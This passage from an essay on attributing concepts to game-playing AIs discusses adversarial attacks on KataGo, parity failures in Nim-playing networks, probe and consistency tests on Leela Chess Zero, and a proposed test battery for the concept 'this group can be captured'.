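The attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two KataGo stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but here the superko rule forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A person can avoid this by not sacrificing the two stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that the sacrifice would not benefit KataGo even without the superko rule.

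KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks moves that the rule currently forbids. But recapturing becomes illegal, and is therefore marked, only after KataGo has given the stones away. To avoid the trap, the network has to predict how the rule will apply two moves later.

Wu changed the superko setting in the network's input for these positions, and its predictions stayed the same, even though the setting decides who wins. He suspects that the network has generalised too far from ordinary games, where similar shapes occur fairly often and the rule almost never matters. The error affects both the policy and the value estimate.

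Two tests for telling a lapse from a gap give the same result for rings but different results for the gift attack. More search fixes the gift error fairly easily because the trap is only two or three moves deep, so the error looks like a lapse if we test whether extra time helps the whole program. But the network's predictions don't respond to the rule at all in these positions, which looks like a gap. The search applies the rules exactly and can supply what the network lacks, so an error that disappears with more search may show that the whole program is competent without showing that its network is.

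Training also worked better against the gift attack. After Wu added positions from it to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at the same setting. This suggests that a narrow error can be much easier to repair than a weakness that takes many forms, like the one with rings, although the test used the old adversary rather than a newly trained one.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

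KataGo has changed considerably since those tests. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks with 18 blocks of layers. They left out a larger 28-block series, which began to appear in May 2024, because supporting it would have taken extra engineering work. In April 2026, the KataGo project announced a still larger network with 40 wider blocks on its training site and began using it for self-play. In July 2026, this was the site's strongest network with a reliable rating.

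The rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, so it is weak evidence of how well the network handles rings. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an adversary against these newer networks or tested a new defence on them. The results for the 2023 and 2024 networks therefore don't measure how the best current version performs. They remain relevant to programs people still use, since *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, has the agents play Go against an 18-block KataGo network of the same design. In Go Magic's podcast conversation, Wu still describes the underlying problem as unsolved, because nobody knows how to make networks reliably robust to such positions.

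### Nim, where no near match will do

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden because its judgements are right in nearly every game. The same style of training can fail visibly in Nim, where players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one below another, and counting the ones in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3, for example, are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Each column contains two ones, so the player to move is losing.

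The rule for telling who is winning at Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because no part of the input is informative without the rest. If part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest may give no clue about who is winning, whereas a partly hidden Go board usually still gives a useful one.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. Because the winning moves are known exactly, the researchers could check the networks' judgements as well as their results. After 500 rounds of training, the value network correctly identified the winner in about 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% of six-heap positions and only about half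 of seven-heap positions. The policy for seven heaps was hardly better than choosing moves at random.

More search did not always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move removes seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy gave removing eight a probability of 97.4%, although the value network correctly rated the result of that move as bad for the player who made it. The published percentages imply that a search with 65,536 simulations tried the winning move once and a search with more than four million tried it about nine times.

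Two control experiments suggest that parity is an important part of the problem. Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in the five-heap game, and the policy became about twice as accurate. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from her own heaps. The best plan is then to remove one counter at a time, which does not require parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

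The controls don't fully explain the collapse on larger boards. The table was no better than the network at estimating who would win with five heaps, and both experiments used only the smallest board. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every type of network or training setting. Their network also read the heaps in order, although the order makes no difference in Nim. They present the experiments as a diagnosis of the difficulty and don't claim to prove that AlphaZero-style training can never master the game.

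They also distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game into familiar territory. An "expert" finds the best move in every legal position, which is closer to robust understanding. The ring adversary starts from an empty board and still wins, so KataGo can't keep the game in familiar territory and falls short of even the champion's standard. Its losses therefore can't be excused by saying that it is a champion but not an expert.

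Comparing Go with Nim helps explain how a superhuman player can have such a gap. In seven-heap Nim, a rule that is nearly right is almost useless, so the network fails in ordinary positions, without an adversary having to search for them. In Go, a rule that works for almost all groups is enough to beat the best human players. Strong play in Go is evidence of a useful approximation, but it doesn't show whether the approximation covers the whole concept.

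### Blind spots in chess

Zhou and Riis also describe failures by Leela Chess Zero that no opponent had trained to cause. In a position from a game against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave the correct first move a probability of only 16.5%, and its search examined more than a million positions without finding the mate. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional chess search would typically find such a mate almost at once.

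They also examined a chess position built to behave like a small game of Nim. The policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the search corrected the error after only a few positions. Leela has some difficulty with parity in chess, but unlike the Nim programs, it can usually correct its errors by searching.

These are individual positions, not a plan that a weak player can repeat. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues attacked only Go programs, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained a comparable adversary for a leading chess program. The lack of a well-known attack would be only weak evidence that chess programs are robust, because KataGo's trouble with rings went unexploited for years before researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

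## What tests would justify attributing a concept

Evidence supports attributing a concept to a system only if a system without the concept would have been less likely to produce that evidence. Decodable concepts and superhuman play are weak evidence by this standard, because a system with only a near match to the concept would usually produce both.

### Three hypotheses and a search for counterexamples

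Suppose that researchers can decode "this group can be captured" from a superhuman Go program, and that exactly one of three hypotheses is true. The program may have the full concept, in which case the decoded variable is correct for every kind of group and the program uses it to choose moves. It may have a near match, which it also uses to choose moves but which is wrong for some class of groups. Or the variable may have no effect on play, even though a probe can read it.

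The three hypotheses in the table start with equal probabilities. Bayes' rule updates them by multiplying each one by the probability of the new evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| | Full concept | Near match | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of superhuman play | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
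| Probability given superhuman play | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Chance of surviving a targeted search for counterexamples | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability if the program survives | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Probability if the program fails | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The table has no row for the probe's success because that result is equally likely under all three hypotheses and so doesn't change their probabilities. Superhuman play is slight evidence that the variable is used, since the program would otherwise need another way of handling captures. But it doesn't distinguish the full concept from a near match, and it raises the probability of the full concept only from 0.333 to 0.375. The search then changes that probability to 0.84 or 0.06, depending on its result.

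This result depends mainly on the assumption that a program without the full concept has only a 0.1 chance of surviving the search. If the search were weaker and such a program had a 0.6 chance, survival would raise the probability that the program has the full concept to only 0.47. The figures for playing strength matter much less. If superhuman play had a probability of just 0.1 when the variable is unused, the probability of the full concept would be 0.47 before the search and 0.89 after the program survived it.

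The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A sceptic who gave the full concept a probability of 0.1, and split the rest equally, would raise it to 0.55 after the program survived the first search. A second search could raise the original 0.84 to 0.98, but only if it were independent of the first, and similar searches tend to miss the same things.

Failing the search doesn't show what is wrong. The odds of a near match versus an unused variable are three to two both before and after the failure, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test.

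### Listing the cases and probing outside the familiar ones

Researchers should first write down which cases the concept covers, listing rare classes separately, so that nobody can exclude a class after the program fails on it. The rules of Go determine which cases belong on the list for capture, but experts would have to decide which belong on the list for king safety in chess, and they might disagree. The list's main weakness is that it contains only classes somebody has thought of, and few people would have listed large rings separately before the ring attack.

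A large random sample cannot replace the list. Suppose a program makes no mistakes in 3,000 random positions. The highest failure rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.1%. That is a bound on the average over positions like those sampled, and it says nothing about the worst case. If large endangered rings make up one position in 10,000, as in the earlier estimate, a program that misjudged every one of them would still have a 74% chance of a perfect score.

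With the classes listed, researchers can fit a probe on some of them and test it on the others. If the network represents danger the same way in every class, a probe for danger fitted only on compact groups and open chains should also work on rings. This test guards against a probe that has only learned a separate cue for each class.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search and did not learn by self-play. They fitted probes for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre, to positions from standard chess. They tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Accuracy fell for every concept and with all three kinds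 of probe. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. With each kind of probe, the smallest drop was for control of the centre, where the same squares matter in both games. They also had only 40 examples of each concept, so the share that a probe recognises has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

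A fall in accuracy can come from the network, the probe or the new positions. Fitting a fresh probe to the new positions can show which. If it does well, the network has the information but in another form. Lomasov and colleagues fitted such probes, and the logistic regression ones did worse on all six concepts than those carried over from standard chess. The Chess960 positions may be harder, or 240 may be too few to fit a good probe, so the evidence for memorisation is weak.

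Chess960 also tests the whole player. The same network drops from about 2,750 Elo in standard chess to nearer amateur level, which is better evidence that its skill depends on familiar arrangements. Changing the rules or the board size can expose knowledge that works only in the usual setting. But a program can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, for example because its input cannot represent the new rule, whereas a person would be told about the change and could practise. KataGo's insensitivity to the superko setting is more damaging to the claim that it has the concept, because its input included the rule.

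### Minimal pairs and two-way interventions

Minimal pairs test whether the program responds to the concept or to something that usually accompanies it. Wang and colleagues' pairs opened a ring without altering any group's fate, so the evaluation should have stayed the same. A program that reacts to closure instead of danger would fail on these pairs. A full test also needs pairs in which the ring stays closed but its fate changes, which a program that rates all large rings as safe would fail. It is hard to build many clean pairs, though, because moving a single stone often changes liberties or the score as well.

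Researchers should test the decoded variable by both removing and inserting it. Removing "in danger" from a threatened group should make the program stop defending it, and inserting "in danger" into a safe group should make the program waste a move on defence. Removal alone is ambiguous, since almost any damage to a network can make it miss a good move. General damage is much less likely to produce one particular unnecessary defence.

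Inserting the concept makes the network misrepresent the board, and some philosophers define representation as requiring the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, which require that a system use the information for its task and be able to misrepresent. The paper's own criteria do not include misrepresentation. Researchers can run the insertion test without settling this dispute, because on either view a predictable error is good evidence that the network uses the information.

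Even a clean result in both directions doesn't rule out that the variable only nearly matches the concept, because a program can depend entirely on a variable that is wrong about rings.

### A search with a declared budget

A failed search for counterexamples means little unless the researchers report the computing power they used, their access to the network, the number of attempts and the program's search settings. Wang and colleagues' first adversary, which won by the passing trick, took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, while the ring adversary took about 14%. A search limited to 1% could have found the passing trick and missed the ring attack.

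The search may also fail because the adversary got stuck. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes nine rounds of alternating training in which three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. Those versions looked robust until the final adversary beat all of them, even when they used a lot of search. Starting adversaries from different points in training helps. Tseng and colleagues began some runs from an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. One run discovered the gift attack, and another found the ring attack independently.

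Counting won games can also mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that a program with more search might lose less often just because it builds fewer rings. They compare this to someone who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if he is bad at identifying them. This is one reason they also tested KataGo directly on positions that were its last chance to win.

The result of a search applies only to the version tested. An attack that worked on the strongest KataGo network of the time also worked on one earlier version, but not on a much earlier one.

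### Consistency checks where nobody knows the answer

In many positions, no one can say what the correct evaluation is, because the program is a better judge than any person. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get round this by comparing a program's answers with each other. They look for rules of the form

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big)$$

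where $f(x)$ is the program's answer for position $x$. If the positions are related in way $P$, the correct answers must be related in way $Q$. When the program's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

They applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not affect the evaluation. Exchanging the two sides' pieces along with the turn to move should not affect it either. Playing the only legal move should leave the evaluation unchanged, and so should playing the move the program rates best. The program searched 400 positions for each evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

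| Check | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, occurring on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). The boards for the rotation check were artificial, since positions with many pieces and no pawns hardly ever arise. The other boards came from the middle of master-level games. In one of these, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

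Fluri and colleagues consider a search of 400 positions enough for superhuman play, though a critic could object that this is very little for a chess engine. When they used eight times as much search, failures on the recommended-move check fell, but only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy.

They also chose boards with a genetic algorithm instead of at random, repeatedly altering and recombining them to increase the disagreement. When Leela searched 1,600 positions, three runs of the algorithm found differences above 0.75 on 0.08% to 0.2% of the boards, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. Random sampling found more of the small differences. Stockfish also failed all four checks, both with its neural network and with its older hand-written evaluation, so inconsistency is not limited to programs that taught themselves.

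These checks concern who is winning, but researchers could test a concept by decoding "the queen can be captured" before and after a rotation. A consistent error would pass any such check. If KataGo rated a ring of stones that was bound to be captured as safe in all eight orientations of the board, it would get a perfect score. A program can also pass because of how its designers built it. AlphaZero-style programs usually give the network the board from the perspective of the player to move, which probably explains why exchanging the sides affected Leela so little.

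### A test for "this group can be captured"

Nobody seems to have run all these tests on one concept in one program. For Go, researchers could start by defining a group as capturable if, under a stated set of rules, the opponent can move next and capture it whatever its owner does. They would then build positions in which the answer depends on a part of the board small enough for a solver program to search completely. They could adapt Lovering and colleagues' method for Hex, which places a pattern at a random spot and scatters other stones around it. They would study positions that depend on repeated captures separately.

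The groups would fall into six classes: compact groups, long open chains, branching groups, small rings, large rings in a corner, and large rings elsewhere on the board, including oblong ones. The chains should be as long as the large rings, so that a failure on rings alone can't be explained by length.

| Part of the test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 600 positions per class, half with a capturable group; the probe is fitted only on groups that are not rings | Accuracy in each ring class within 5 points of accuracy on new positions without rings |
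| Choice of move | 300 last-chance positions per class | Error rate in each class at most 5 points above the human group's |
| Minimal pairs | 200 pairs where only the ring's fate changes and 200 where only its closure does | Correct response in at least 190 of each 200 |
| Intervention | "In danger" removed from 200 threatened groups and inserted into 200 safe ones, for rings and for compact groups | Effect on defensive moves in rings at least half that in compact groups, and three times that of random edits of equal size |
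| Consistency | 1,000 unsolved positions in all eight orientations | Same verdict on the group in all eight for at least 980 |
| Search for counterexamples | Two adversaries, each with up to 25% of the computing power used to train the program | Neither wins more than 5% of 400 games by capturing a group the human group would have saved |

The pass marks are judgement calls, and it is most important that researchers set them before seeing any results. They should compare the probe with a baseline that receives the program's full input, including KataGo's liberty counts and ladder map. KataGo normally averages its move probabilities over the board's symmetries, which would hide disagreements, so the consistency check should use single evaluations.

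For the human comparison, researchers could recruit 40 casual players ranked between 10 and 5 kyu, well above beginners and well below experts. Each would see 15 last-chance positions from every class, 90 in all, mixed with 30 quiet positions so that players couldn't infer from being asked that a group is in danger. That gives 600 human answers per class. If both the players and the program were wrong about 10% of the time, the standard error of the difference between their error rates would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more because each person answers several times. A margin of five points would therefore be larger than most differences due to chance.

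Wang and colleagues found that many positions offer moves that are neither right nor wrong but only postpone the decision. To score such a move, whether the program or a person made it, the solver could play on against it until the group is either captured or safe. The program should take this part of the test several times, with search ranging from none to 65,536 visits, because the network alone may fail where the whole program succeeds.

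One of the two adversaries would start from a known ring adversary and the other from a player that had never learned to attack rings. For the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, a quarter of the training compute is about 4,000 days on one graphics processor, so this step would take by far the most compute. Before it, a genetic algorithm could use less compute to search for positions where the network's output differs from the solver's, although some of these positions might never arise in a game.

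The pattern of results would help identify the fault. A program that passes the probe test but chooses badly has the information and doesn't act on it. A program that fails both the probe test and the choice test, but only on rings, has a concept that nearly matches the intended one. If it passes everything except the search, the adversary has probably found a class missing from the list, which researchers should then add. People who know about rings would have designed most of these tests, so only the open-ended search is likely to find a different weakness.

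### How strict the standard should be

Since every human player makes mistakes, the standard should depend on how errors are spread across the classes. Suppose one player is wrong in 10% of positions in each of the six classes, while another is never wrong in five classes but is wrong 60% of the time in the sixth, large rings elsewhere on the board. Both average 10%. The first player is careless, but only the second has a gap that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. Setting a separate pass mark for each class, based on human performance, would distinguish the two.

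Amateurs would pass the test of choosing moves more or less by definition, since their own results set the pass mark. They are less certain to pass the other tests. A person who estimated her chances in a position, and a week later in its mirror image, would probably give two different numbers. The adversary search has no human equivalent, but as a rough substitute, strong players could study one amateur's games and look for a kind of group that she loses every time. If most amateurs had such a weakness, the pass mark for the adversary search would be too strict.

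Freeborn intends his account of understanding to apply to both people and machines, which is a good reason to hold them to the same tests. But he treats understanding as a matter of degree, so his account doesn't provide a pass mark.

How much evidence to demand can reasonably depend on what someone will do with the answer. Suppose relying on the program brings a benefit $B$ if it has the full concept and a loss $L$ if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that it has the concept, relying on it is worthwhile when

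$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

After a successful probe and superhuman play, the probability that the program has the concept is 0.375, so the expected benefit of relying on it exceeds the expected loss only if the loss from an error is less than 0.6 times the benefit. After the program has also survived the search for failures, the probability is 0.84, and the loss can be up to 5.4 times the benefit. A probability of 0.375 might be enough for a teaching program that highlights endangered groups for beginners, because a wrong highlight does little harm. Even 0.84 probably would not be enough for a server that used the program to decide which groups are dead in games for prize money. Players would have a reason to look for its mistakes, and if the loss were twenty times the benefit, the probability would have to be above 0.95.

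On this approach, the required evidence varies but the concept stays the same. Harding instead makes the attribution itself relative to a task, so a network could represent danger for the purpose of highlighting groups but not for settling disputes. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes attributions less general and so weaker as explanations. The objection is persuasive for Go, because the rules give "can be captured" the same meaning for every purpose. If a near match is good enough for the beginners' program, its makers can say that the program detects danger to groups other than large rings. This claim is narrower than saying that the program understands capture, and it shows users where to be careful.
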